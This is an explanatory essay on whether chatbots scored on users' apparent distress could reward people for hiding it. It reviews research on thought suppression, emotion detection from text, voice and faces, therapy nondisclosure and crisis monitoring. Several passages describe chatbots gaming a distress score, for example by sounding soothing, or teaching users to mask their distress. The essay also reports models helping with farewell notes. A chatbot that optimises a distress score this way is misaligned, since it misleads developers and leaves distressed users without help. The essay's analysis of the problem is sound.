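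People thought about the bear less while suppressing the thought than others did while trying to think about it. But those who had suppressed it first then thought about it more than people who had been free to think about it from the start. This rebound effect was 0.57 standard deviations, although task order complicates the comparison, since the group that suppressed first was thinking about the bear later in the session and may have been more tired.

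Wegner's ironic process theory explains this with two mental processes. One searches for something else to think about, which takes effort, while the other checks almost effortlessly whether the unwanted thought has returned. This checking keeps the letter close to mind. The woman stays distracted as long as the search works well. If she is exhausted or has to do something else at the same time, the search falters while the checking continues, and she thinks about the letter more than if she had not tried to avoid it.

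Wegner also proposed that distractions become reminders. If the woman stares at a lamp to take her mind off the letter, the lamp may remind her of it the next day. If so, a chatbot that helped her push the debt out of mind could earn a good score at 1:20 a.m. but leave her worse off by breakfast.

### How well the rebound holds up

The rebound became a common reason for therapists to warn against suppressing thoughts. *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001), an early review of the experiments, found a small to moderate rebound effect. The effect was no larger among people with clinical diagnoses, although few studies had included them.

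*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies. Among people with no other task, those suppressing a thought had it far less often than those concentrating on it. The difference was 1.38 standard deviations, partly because the comparison group was thinking about the target on purpose. When people also had to do something demanding, such as remembering a string of numbers, suppression made the unwanted thought more frequent or easier to bring to mind, by 0.34 standard deviations. This supports one of Wegner's predictions, but the estimate comes from only seven comparisons with 355 people.

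The average rebound after suppression was 0.19 standard deviations, but publication bias may explain it. Results from small studies vary widely, and journals have tended to publish the striking ones. This bias makes the smallest published studies report the largest effects, a pattern researchers can use to estimate what a very large study would find. When Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis did so, the estimated rebound fell to −0.07, which they could not distinguish from zero. They warn that such corrections are unreliable when results vary as much as these do, and they call for large replications before anyone concludes that the effect does not exist.

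Most of the experiments also lasted ten minutes or less. The exception is a 1994 study of 32 people that lasted four days. Those who suppressed a thought had it much more often than the comparison group, by 1.67 standard deviations. One study this small is weak evidence, but four days is much closer to how long someone might avoid thinking about a debt.

A rebound, where it does occur, has other possible explanations. Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, point out that Wegner's instructions told people what to do "every time" the bear came to mind, which may have led them to expect failure. The instructions also didn't specify how to suppress the thought, so one person might have tried to blank out all thought while another repeated a tune. People may also notice the bear returning, conclude that they must want to think about it, and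 do so once they are allowed to.

### Learning not to remember

A different procedure, think/no-think, gives a more favorable picture of thought suppression. Anderson and Green introduced it in 2001. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, a review of both kinds of experiment, describes how it works:

1. Participants learn several dozen pairs of items, usually words, so that one word in each pair reminds them of the other.
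2. The experimenter shows them most of the reminder words again. For some they recall the partner word, and for others they keep it out of mind while looking at the reminder.
3. The experimenter leaves out the remaining pairs at this stage, so that they can serve as a baseline.
4. In a surprise test at the end, participants try to recall all the partner words.

People remember the words they kept out of mind less well than the baseline words. Memories fade without practice, but nobody practiced the baseline words either, so the effort of suppression seems to have weakened the memory further.

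The forgetting usually appears even when the test uses a new reminder, such as "insect" and the letter r for "roach", though the effect is less robust. This suggests that suppression weakens the memory itself, not just its link to the original reminder.

The effect is small to moderate in healthy people. Several studies have failed to find it, and a large multi-laboratory replication is under way. Niczyporuk also reviews experiments with more personal material. In one, people who suppressed images of events they feared later felt less anxious about them. In others, suppressing memories of their own immoral acts weakened people's unpleasant feelings about them.

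### Three days of suppressing fears

In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (2023), Mamat and Anderson tested whether practice at suppressing thoughts could help people in their own lives. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they recruited 120 adults from 16 countries and trained them by video call. Participants listed future events they feared, events they hoped for and neutral events, and chose a reminder word for each. The woman with the debt might have chosen "court" for her fear that the collector would sue her.

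The researchers then assigned 61 people to suppress some of their fears and 59 to suppress neutral events. Each time a reminder word appeared, participants had four seconds to recognize the event it stood for and block any further thought or image of that event. They did this 36 times for each event over three days. They also practiced imagining other events, which were hopeful for half of the participants and neutral for the rest.

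Immediately after training, people remembered fewer details of the suppressed events than of baseline events, and the suppressed events had become less vivid. Suppressed fears also caused less anxiety. Fifteen of the 61 people felt more anxious about their suppressed fears than before, but the same number felt more anxious about fears they had left alone, so suppression had not raised the risk. On a combined measure of mental health, people who suppressed fears improved more than those who suppressed neutral events. This difference and the extra drop in anxiety about suppressed events both only narrowly reached statistical significance.

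Three months later, suppressed fears were no longer harder to remember, less vivid or less upsetting than baseline fears, and the two groups no longer differed on the combined measure. But depression was still below its starting level in the group that had suppressed fears, while the change in the other group was too small to be reliable. Across all three assessments, depression fell faster in the group that had suppressed fears. People who were more anxious at the start improved more, but only if they had suppressed fears.

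Mamat and Anderson found that practice at imagining hopeful events did no more for mental health than practice at imagining neutral ones. The result is relevant to a chatbot that responds to dread by describing a happy ending, although they did not test conversation.

Their method also differs from ordinary avoidance, because participants had to look at a reminder of the fear and recognize what it meant before they stopped the thought. To practice this, the woman with the debt would look at the collector's letter and refuse to imagine ruin, rather than leave the letter in a drawer.

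### Weighing the two traditions

Niczyporuk gives more weight to the think/no-think experiments because their results replicate better and a memory test depends less on introspection than counting one's own thoughts does. Depending on the review, 18% to 46% of the comparisons in the white bear studies went in the opposite direction from a rebound. She concludes that healthy people can suppress thoughts effectively, especially in the short term, and that nobody has convincingly demonstrated a paradoxical rebound.

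She also questions surveys that link thought suppression to depression and anxiety. Most use a questionnaire that mixes items about trying to push thoughts away with items about how often unwanted thoughts intrude. People who have more unwanted thoughts have more to suppress, and when researchers score the two kinds of item separately, the intrusions usually account for the link with poor mental health.

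The case for suppression is weaker for people who are already ill. Patients with post-traumatic stress disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder typically try to push thoughts away and fail. Exposure therapy, which has them face those thoughts, is a recommended treatment for both conditions. In pooled think/no-think studies of people with clinical or milder symptoms, the forgetting effect is not reliable. Mamat and Anderson found the largest benefits among anxious participants, perhaps because three days of training gave them a skill they had lacked. But other laboratories need to repeat the experiment, because Niczyporuk knows of no other on how suppressing personally important thoughts affects mental health, and Anderson helped invent the procedure it uses.

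Researchers in both traditions agree that suppression takes effort. Competing tasks, fatigue and lack of sleep make it less effective, and many people who write to a chatbot at one in the morning are tired. Someone who could put the letter out of mind on a quiet afternoon may fail at that hour, which is when a soothing reply most encourages her to try.

It is therefore too strong to say that hidden distress always stays intact or that a suppressed thought always comes back stronger. The two strategies would also mislead a developer at different times. If the woman hides her panic, a score based on her last message overstates her relief at once, because hiding changes what she shows much more than what she feels. If she manages to stop thinking about the letter, she may really feel better that night, and the score would be accurate. It would become misleading later if she also leaves the letter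 unanswered.

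## Whether words, faces and voices reveal felt distress

To measure how upset the woman with the $9,000 debt is, a developer needs a program that scores her words. Suppose her last message reads, "I'm fine now, thanks. I put the letter back in the drawer." Developers have three main ways to score such a message, and each can get it wrong.

### From a message to a score

The simplest method counts words. Psychologists draw up "emotion dictionaries", which World Happiness Report (2022) describes as lists of words usually associated with a particular emotion, and a program calculates what share of a text's words are on each list. The best-known program is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count). Suppose the positive list includes "fine" and "thanks" and the negative list includes "panicking" and "afraid". Two of the woman's 12 words are positive and none is negative, so she scores 17% positive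 and 0% negative and looks content. If she had written "I'm not panicking any more", the program would have counted "panicking" as negative and ignored the "not".

A trained classifier learns from examples. Its builders ask people to label thousands of messages as distressed or not, then adjust the program until its answers match the labels. In a simple version, every word carries a weight and the program adds the weights up. If "fine" has a weight of −1.2, "thanks" −0.9, "letter" +0.1 and the other words 0, the total is −2.0, and a standard formula converts this to a probability of distress:

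1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

The classifier gives "drawer" no weight because few messages in the training set linked drawers with distress. More advanced classifiers weigh words in combination and can handle phrases like "not panicking", but they still learn to reproduce the labelers' impressions of distress.

The newest method is to ask a language model for a judgment. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, prompted models to answer as if they were the person who had recorded a diary entry, to use contextual reasoning, and to give a rating from 0 to 100. A model given the whole debt conversation might infer that the woman is avoiding the letter and rate her distress at 60. That would be too high if she had put the letter away because she had already written to the card company. If her last message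 had been only "I'm fine now, thanks", even a very good judge could have learned almost nothing from it about her distress.

### Agreement with onlookers and agreement with the speaker

A program's accuracy can mean its agreement with outside observers or with the person who has the feeling. Programs do much better by the first standard. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), for example, reports a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4o's ratings of how pleasant pictures were and people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. This result doesn't show that GPT-4o can tell how a particular person feels at a given moment.

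*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared outsiders' labels with the emotions writers said they had felt. Both human annotators and language models had significant trouble matching the writers' own labels, although the models did better on nearly every comparison. Human annotators did better when demographically similar to the writer.

A study of recorded speech shows how far the two standards can diverge. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech, then tested them on 273 monologues of about two minutes each, whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. The ratings covered valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and activation (how calm or worked up the person is). The measure of agreement runs up to 1, and a value near 0 means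 that the model's ratings give almost no information about the speakers' own.

| What the model judged | Agreement with observers | Agreement with the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, from the voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Valence, from the voice | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Valence, from the words | 0.62 to 0.64 | 0.31 to 0.32 |

The observers' ratings of activation did not agree at all with the speakers' own, so the observers did no better than the voice model. A developer who checked the model only against observers would mistakenly think it could tell when people are agitated, and training it further on observers' labels would not solve the problem.

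The results were much better when people talked about something important to them. A language model's agreement on valence reached 0.8 for the monologues with the highest personal significance and was close to zero for the least significant ones. The same model had also classified the monologues by significance, so the contrast needs confirmation. If it holds, a program should be able to detect that the woman feels bad when she describes the debt at one in the morning. It would have more trouble distinguishing panic from exhausted gloom, because those differ mainly in activation.

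A speaker's rating can itself be part of the display, but it is the closest available check.

### Counting words

Counts of emotion words match people's own reports of their feelings poorly. In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) used four studies in which young adults reported their feelings throughout the day. The emotion words in their Facebook posts neither predicted these reports nor followed from them. In simulations with many more observations, significant relationships appeared, but in three of six models they ran in the wrong direction. A large company could therefore find a highly significant but misleading link between emotion words and mood.

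When human judges read the same Facebook posts and rated how emotional they were, their ratings consistently predicted how the writers felt. The posts contained information about feelings that the word lists missed, so the lists didn't fail simply because people keep their feelings off Facebook.

*The Language of Well-Being* tested everyday speech, where people have less time to edit themselves. For a week, 185 students wore a device that recorded parts of their conversations, and reported their emotions four times a day. Across 1,579 observations, LIWC's emotion scores had no significant association with how the students said they felt. Results are slightly better over longer periods. In *From Affect to Values*, text-based scores for 230 people correlated at 0.26 with how much negative emotion they reported over the past month, which accounts for only about 7% of the differences in what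 they reported.

The choice of scoring method matters more for anxiety, which a distress score is meant to track, than for positive emotion. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* compared language models' scores with those from LIWC, a word-counting program, for the same days. The scores correlated at 0.63 for positive emotion but only 0.08 for anxiety. Two developers using different methods could therefore score the same conversations for anxiety and reach unrelated conclusions about which ones had gone well.

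### Language models and diaries

The best recent evidence on whether language models can infer feelings from words comes from people who reported their feelings during daily life. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) had 19 adults use a support chatbot for 14 days. In each of 1,093 sessions, the participant described an event and rated their feelings on nine-point scales before the chatbot replied. A language model estimated the same ratings from the description, and participants did not see its estimates.

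For valence, the model's estimates correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.67 and were off by 1.2 points on average. The correlation for a word list was 0.32. For arousal, another name for activation, the correlations were only 0.24 for the model and 0.02 for the word list. Eight of the 19 participants said the system got the general direction of a feeling right but misjudged its strength. One explained, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad."

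These conditions made the model's task easier. Participants deliberately described emotional events, and the system stored their corrections and the differences between its earlier estimates and their ratings. No participant was in psychological or psychiatric treatment. An ordinary chatbot would usually have less information about its user, and the user would usually be in more trouble.

Participants' ratings of how well the chatbot understood them were almost unrelated to the size of its errors (correlations between −0.01 and 0.10). They had not seen its scores, and they judged understanding by whether it asked about their situation and acknowledged their feelings. So a developer can't check a distress score by asking users whether the chatbot seemed to understand them.

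Ringwald and colleagues tested a wider range of problems with less text. For about two weeks, 108 adults recorded a daily one-minute diary entry about the day's most significant event and filled in an 81-item questionnaire. Six language models scored the transcripts, and the researchers averaged the models' scores. Across five kinds of psychological difficulty, these scores had an average correlation of 0.42 with people's usual levels on the questionnaire. They matched people's own reports about as closely as ratings by friends, relatives and clinicians do. For negative affectivity, the tendency to feel emotions such as worry and sadness, the correlation was 0.61.

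But a developer who rewards a drop in distress needs to know whether a person feels better than before, not whether she is generally more anxious than other people. For day-to-day changes, the average correlation fell to 0.28. The correlation for negative affectivity was 0.43, which means the two measures shared about 18% of their variation. Changes within a single conversation may be even harder to detect, because there is less text to compare.

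### Scowls and smiles

Some companies also sell software that infers emotions from faces. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the research on whether faces can support such inferences. They distinguished reliability, which is how often angry people scowl, from specificity, which is how often people who scowl are angry. In the studies they reviewed, adults scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry. That is more often than chance, but a scowl detector would still miss most anger. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

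Smiles are only somewhat better evidence. An earlier review by Rainer Reisenzein and colleagues (2013) found that people usually smile when amused, but that smiling has a weak to moderate link with other pleasant emotions. People also smile to be polite or to cover embarrassment. Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl.

Dacher Keltner and other defenders of basic emotion theory, which holds that some emotions have characteristic expressions, replied that this criticism targets an outdated version of the theory. They argue that each emotion has a family of varied expressions, and that people convey feelings through voice, posture and gaze as well as the face. If they are right, a test that looks only for a scowl would underestimate how much people reveal about their feelings.

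Alan Cowen, Keltner and colleagues supported this view in 2021 with a study of about 6 million videos from 144 countries. They used a program to classify facial expressions and found that 16 kinds tended to occur in similar situations around the world. Barrett answered that the program had learned its categories from human raters, so it measured how faces look to observers. Nobody had asked the people in the videos what they felt. The study is good evidence that expressions vary with the situation, but it does not show that a particular guest smiling at a wedding is happy.

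### How much people show in different countries

The gap between felt and expressed emotion also varies between countries. In *Is Societal Progress Muting the Expressivity of Negative Emotions?* (Yeung, Lun and colleagues, 2026), 12,549 people in 48 nations, most of them students, rated how often they felt and how often they expressed 30 emotions. On average, they expressed negative emotions less often than they felt them, by 0.60 standard deviations. This gap was largest in Switzerland, at 1.16, and smallest in Ghana, at 0.13. The average gap for positive emotions was 0.24.

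Respondents in Serbia and Ghana reported feeling negative emotions equally often, averaging 3.96 in both countries. But for expressing those emotions, the average was 3.23 in Serbia and 3.85 in Ghana. Measuring distress only by expression would have made Serbians seem much less distressed than Ghanaians.

People held back their distress more in countries with higher trust, better-run institutions and higher human development. Individualism, a common explanation for such differences, did not predict how much people held back. Yeung and colleagues suggest that where institutions work well, people have less need to show distress to get a problem fixed. The study can't establish that this is the cause, but the link with development appeared again in a second sample of 65 nations.

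People reported both how often they felt negative emotions and how often they expressed them, and those emotions included boredom and sleepiness, so the figures do not directly measure hidden distress. Within a typical country, people who said they felt negative emotions more often also said they expressed them more often, with a correlation of about 0.79. Expression may therefore be a reasonable guide to feeling among people from the same country, but a poor one across countries. A developer that released whichever chatbot had the calmest-seeming users could end up choosing one because more of its users were in Switzerland, not because its users felt less distress.

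### What the European Union bans

Partly because of this unreliability, the European Union's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025. The Act's preamble cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems, because emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within the same person. It lists their main shortcomings as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalizability, closely matching the terms of Barrett's review.

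Its other reason is power, since an employee or a pupil can rarely refuse and a wrong reading could lead to unfair treatment. That reason would still apply even if the systems became accurate.

The ban would not cover most of the scores a chatbot developer might use. The European Commission's guidelines limit it to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and patterns of typing. A program that scores only the content of typed messages falls outside it, and so does a chatbot that people use at home. There is better evidence for judging valence from text than from faces, so treating them differently has some basis, but the ban also allows crude word counts.

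### Recognizing a crisis and acting on it

A system can also read distress correctly and still respond badly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and listed what a good reply to each conversation should do. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognizing the crisis, 70.3% for directing the user to help, and 46.0% for calming the situation.

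Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which a model had met every criterion for recognition. In 35.3% of these, the model left out at least one step toward help that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. In 18% of the incomplete cases, the final reply offered no route to human help, and in 5.5% no reply in the conversation did.

These users were invented, so the test measures agreement with clinicians, not with anyone's felt distress. Indirect signs of distress can be harder to catch. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes more than 50,000 simulated conversations run by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior. Leading models were much less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent.

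### Why a fairly accurate score can fail as a reward

The 0.67 correlation that Quan and colleagues found for valence means the model's estimates share about 45% of their variation with people's own ratings. The rest reflects other things, including the model's mistakes and how people word their messages. Training a chatbot on the estimates would reward it for changing these other things, which nothing in the diary study did.

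In the study, nine of the 19 participants said they had adapted their wording or approach to suit the companion. One softened her language because the companion kept exaggerating her feelings. If many users did the same, a companion that overreacted would receive milder messages from people who felt no better. Training that rewarded milder user messages would then make overreaction more common.

The model also misjudged how people's arousal changed during the conversations. Participants reported an average rise of about 0.3 points, partly because people who began dejected or calm became more energized. But the model's estimates went from 0.1 points too low before the conversation to 1.1 points too low after it, which implied that arousal had fallen by about 0.6 points. The model had processed the chatbot's replies as well as the user's, so guidance meant to calm people may have lowered its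 estimates whether or not the guidance worked. A chatbot trained on such estimates could raise its score by sounding soothing. However, the model also underestimated how much more pleasant people felt, which made the chatbot look less helpful than it was.

Passive studies can also miss replies that are rare before training. Suppose 5 replies in 1,000 make users hide their distress. The other 995 almost entirely determine the correlation, so the score looks sound. If training makes such replies common, the old correlation no longer describes the chatbot's conversations.

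A more accurate score leaves a chatbot less room to improve the score without relieving distress, and a correlation of 0.67 is a much better starting point than 0.02. But neither Quan and colleagues nor Ringwald and colleagues trained a chatbot to improve the scores they tested. To find out whether a score stays accurate under such training, a developer would have to train a chatbot on it, ask users privately how they feel, and check whether the score still agrees with their answers.

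## Whether people learn to mask when showing distress costs them

One participant in the diary study by Quan and colleagues softened her language because the chatbot kept exaggerating her feelings, even though this was only a nuisance. Showing distress can have far worse consequences, such as a lost promotion, a loss of privacy or a stay in a locked ward.

### Smiling for a wage

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild studied people whose employers pay them to control the emotions they show. For her 1983 book *The Managed Heart*, she sat in on training at Delta Air Lines and interviewed flight attendants. She called this work emotional labor and defined it as managing feelings "to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display" (quoted in *Self-worth, emotional labor, work engagement, and anxiety among nurses*). Employers set display rules, which are norms for the emotions workers should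 show. Delta's rule was to smile warmly, even at rude passengers.

Attendants could follow the rule by surface acting, which means displaying an emotion one does not feel, or by deep acting, which means trying to change the feeling itself so that the display comes naturally. Delta's trainers taught deep acting when they told attendants to think of the cabin as their own living room, or of an angry passenger as someone with a hidden trouble. Deep acting resembles reappraisal, while surface acting resembles expressive suppression combined with a feigned emotion.

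Hochschild also studied bill collectors, whose employers wanted them to show suspicion and sometimes open hostility. The man who phones the woman with the $9,000 debt may be hiding some sympathy for her.

Surface acting, or faking emotions, tends to go with poor well-being. *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (Hülsheger and Schewe, 2011) combined 95 studies. Surface acting and the clash between feelings and display rules that prompts it correlated at 0.39 to 0.48 with signs of impaired well-being, such as exhaustion, and at −0.24 to −0.40 with job attitudes, such as satisfaction. Surface acting also had slightly negative correlations with performance. Deep acting was only weakly related to well-being and job attitudes, and it correlated at 0.37 with customer satisfaction.

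Later reviews found a similar division. Humphrey (2023), in *Emotional labor and employee outcomes*, combined 175 studies of burnout and job satisfaction and concluded that emotional labor can harm or benefit workers, depending on the kind of acting they do. *Persona-mediated dissociation* cites a recent meta-analysis that linked surface acting to depression, anxiety and insomnia but found no consistent link for deep acting.

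These correlations do not establish that faking wears people out. QIC-WD's *Emotional Labor*, a guide for child welfare agencies, notes that the meta-analyses report associations, not causes. An exhausted attendant may fake warmth because they have none left. Rude passengers could cause both the faking and the exhaustion, and a gloomy person may answer every question on a form gloomily. Some researchers instead question the same workers day after day, which rules out stable personality differences as the explanation. In these studies, surface acting is linked to poor recovery after work more consistently than deep acting is, but a day full of rude passengers could still cause both the surface acting and the poor recovery.

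The research makes a stronger case that people will mask for a wage than that masking harms them.

### Software that listens for tone

Software can check whether a call center worker follows a display rule on every call, whereas a supervisor in an aircraft cabin sees few of an attendant's smiles. The American company Cogito developed a program that analyzes a worker's voice during the call and shows prompts on her screen, such as a coffee cup when she sounds tired. She can satisfy the prompt by putting on a brighter voice. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act treat tracking call center workers' emotions by voice as prohibited but allow call centers to track customers' anger.

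In 2024 SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company, announced a tool that makes an angry caller's voice sound calmer before the worker hears it, without changing the words. SoftBank presented it as protection against abusive customers. It may well make the worker's day easier, and a calmer worker may also solve more problems. But the tool masks the caller's anger without the caller doing anything, and the caller is still as angry as before. Anyone who scored the converted audio would record a calm customer.

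### What clients keep from their therapists

Many people hide distress even in therapy, where they pay to talk about what troubles them. The psychologists Barry Farber, Matthew Blanchard and Melanie Love asked 547 therapy clients whether they had ever lied to a therapist about any of 58 topics. According to Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists*, 93% had lied about at least one. The most common lie, admitted by 54%, was about how bad they felt.

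*Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017) reports that 31% of the same sample had lied about suicidal thoughts. To find out why, Blanchard and Farber analyzed short essays by 66 clients who had hidden such thoughts (*It is never okay to talk about suicide*, 2020). Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalization, which many expected even if they admitted only mild thoughts. Shame mattered too, but less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled.

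Blanchard and Farber describe these clients as weighing risks against benefits, often with exaggerated ideas of the risks. Invented numbers show how much the exaggeration can matter. Suppose a client values the relief of telling her therapist at 10 points and would count a forced hospital stay as a loss of 100. If the real chance of a stay is 2%, telling is worth

10 − (0.02 × 100) = 8

and she should speak. If she believes the chance is 30%, telling seems to be worth

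10 − (0.30 × 100) = −20

and she keeps quiet. The therapist may never have hospitalized anyone for a passing thought, but the client acts on the cost she expects. A clear explanation of when hospitalization happens could change her answer without any change in the policy.

Shame appears to matter more in other samples. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* surveyed two groups of Americans about abuse, sexual assault, depression and suicidal thoughts. Of those who had faced at least one of these, 40% to 47.5% had kept one or more from a clinician. More than 70% of those who withheld something said they were embarrassed, and more than half did not want to be judged or lectured. *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians* (Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 6,770 people in 12 countries who had at some time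 thought about suicide. The share who had hidden it from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States, and the most common kind of reason was a negative inner experience. Embarrassment is also a reason to hide distress, but a promise of confidentiality does less to remove it.

Some clients go beyond staying silent about their distress and pretend to recover. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* (2026) analyzed 90 TikTok videos about such concealment. About a third presented honesty as something that clinicians or parents punish, and nine were about faked improvement that others mistook for progress. People who post such videos are not a random sample of patients, but *When the clinician becomes the manager* describes the same pattern from the clinician's side: a patient who learns that disclosure leads to surveillance or admission may hide her suicidal intent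 while keeping every appointment and completing the safety plan, so that her chart looks excellent.

### Telling a machine

If people hide distress because they fear what a listener will think or do, they might be franker with a machine. Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested this in 2014. They brought 239 adults to a laboratory for a simulated clinic interview with an animated figure on a screen. According to Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, the researchers told some participants that a computer ran the interviewer and others that a person was operating it.

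Participants who believed only a computer was involved disclosed more and reported less fear of disclosing. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* quotes the researchers' explanation that the benefit comes from "the sense that no one is observing or judging". If so, the benefit should disappear once people suspect that somebody will read the transcript.

Newer experiments show less of an advantage for machines in getting people to disclose. In *Digital Confessions* (2024), 286 people disclosed equally intimate things to a chatbot and to a human. They feared judgment less from the chatbot but trusted the human more, and these effects may have canceled out. Only a sense of anonymity directly affected how intimate their disclosures were. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment in which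 people revealed more to a chatbot when they believed it was a person.

Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things others don't. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with a doctor in the room, 4.23 with a doctor typing and 3.85 with a chatbot. The last two averages did not differ reliably, perhaps because many participants in the typing-doctor group thought they were dealing with a machine. The study measured willingness to disclose in an imagined consultation, not actual disclosure, and people who already choose to confide in a chatbot probably differ from people asked to imagine it.

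Military screening suggests that the consequences of disclosing distress matter more than whether the listener is a machine. American soldiers returning from deployment completed a computer-based health assessment under their own names, and the army could read their answers. They were two to four times as likely to report mental health problems when they took the tests anonymously, according to Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops*. A coauthor of the study cited worries about their careers and how others would see them.

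Being fully open with a chatbot may not bring help. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29. She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, but her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how much she was suffering. Her mother believes that without the chatbot, people who could help would have learned more about her distress. One case cannot show whether that is true, since she might otherwise have told nobody. A psychologist who read the conversations criticized the chatbot for never exploring why she would not confide in her therapist.

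### When someone is watching

Many American schools use software that scans students' messages, searches and documents for signs of self-harm and alerts staff. This can bring help to a student who has told no one, but every other student also learns that writing something sad may lead to a call home. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, 58% of students agreed that, because of monitoring, they do not share their true thoughts or ideas, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. The answers are self-reported, and "true thoughts" covers much more than distress.

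After Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues (2016) examined about 2.5 million posts from the communities that had used them. Members had moved to altered spellings that the restrictions missed, so a count of the restricted tags would have suggested that the problem was shrinking. Posts under the new tags showed more signs of self-harm and vulnerability than those under the old ones.

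People often fear crisis responses because they don't know what will follow. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* had begun seeing a university counselor but held back about suicidal thoughts, "because I don't know what she'll do if I tell her." Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth* reports that 39% of 513 young Australians who had been in therapy and had thought about suicide had never told their clinician.

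OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, introduced in May 2026, removes some of this uncertainty. A user can name someone for ChatGPT to alert. If the user talks about suicide, ChatGPT warns that it may notify that person, and trained staff review the case before any message goes out. The message gives the general reason but no part of the conversation. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told the reporters that the feature was a step in the right direction, but a small one because it is optional and leaves the responsibility with the user. OpenAI has not released figures on the feature's use, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warning makes people stop talking.

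An automatic alert helps only users who still disclose that they are in danger. Suppose that 60 of every 100 users in danger disclose it and 20% of those 60 get help from a person, which is 12 people. If an alert doubles that share to 40% but halves the number who disclose to 30, 12 people still get help. The number of alarming messages has also fallen by half, which a developer could mistake for an improvement in users' mental health. Crisis responses may still save people who would otherwise get no help, but a developer has to count the people who stopped disclosing as well as those who got help.

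### Infants who stop crying

People can learn to show less distress without planning to, and one much-disputed study suggests that infants do. Wendy Middlemiss and colleagues (2012) followed 25 infants, aged 4 to 10 months, in a five-day residential sleep program in New Zealand. Staff did not respond to the infants' cries as they fell asleep. The researchers measured cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, in the saliva of infants and mothers on the first and third days. By the third day, the infants no longer cried at bedtime and their mothers' cortisol had fallen, but the infants' cortisol had not. The researchers inferred that the infants were still distressed but had stopped signaling it.

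If that is right, it is a clear case of masking. But the study had no comparison group and did not measure the infants' cortisol at home, so nobody knows whether their levels were higher than usual. Being in an unfamiliar building could also have kept their cortisol high. Anna Price, Harriet Hiscock and Michael Gradisar raised objections like these in a published letter defending the safety of sleep training.

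Gradisar and colleagues (2016) then ran a randomized trial with 43 infants aged 6 to 16 months. Some parents waited longer and longer before responding to cries, others moved bedtime later, and a third group received only information about sleep. Infants in the first two groups fell asleep faster, and their cortisol declined somewhat compared with the third group's. A year later, the researchers found no differences between the groups in the children's behavior or attachment to their parents.

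This is reassuring but far from conclusive. The team sampled cortisol in the morning and afternoon, not at bedtime, when the Middlemiss study had found the mismatch. The trial had about 14 infants in each group. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.07 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate harm. A larger Australian trial that began with 326 infants found neither harm nor lasting benefit at age six, though its families used gentler methods than leaving infants alone. A parent in the next room can't tell from the silence whether an infant has given up on being heard or has learned to fall asleep.

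### How a chatbot could teach masking by accident

This can happen even when nobody wants people to stay silent. An airline wants pleasant flights, a therapist who sends a client to a hospital wants to keep her alive, and a school wants to find the student in danger. But the person who shows distress is still worse off for showing it, so she learns to hide it.

Users who learn to hide distress from a chatbot could reinforce the behavior that taught them to hide it. Suppose training already favors a cool reply with a helpline number, and the woman with the debt gets one on Monday after writing that she can't stop shaking. On Thursday she is shaking again, but she asks only how credit card interest works. Her calm messages make the cool reply look even more successful, and as it becomes more common, more users learn to hide their distress.

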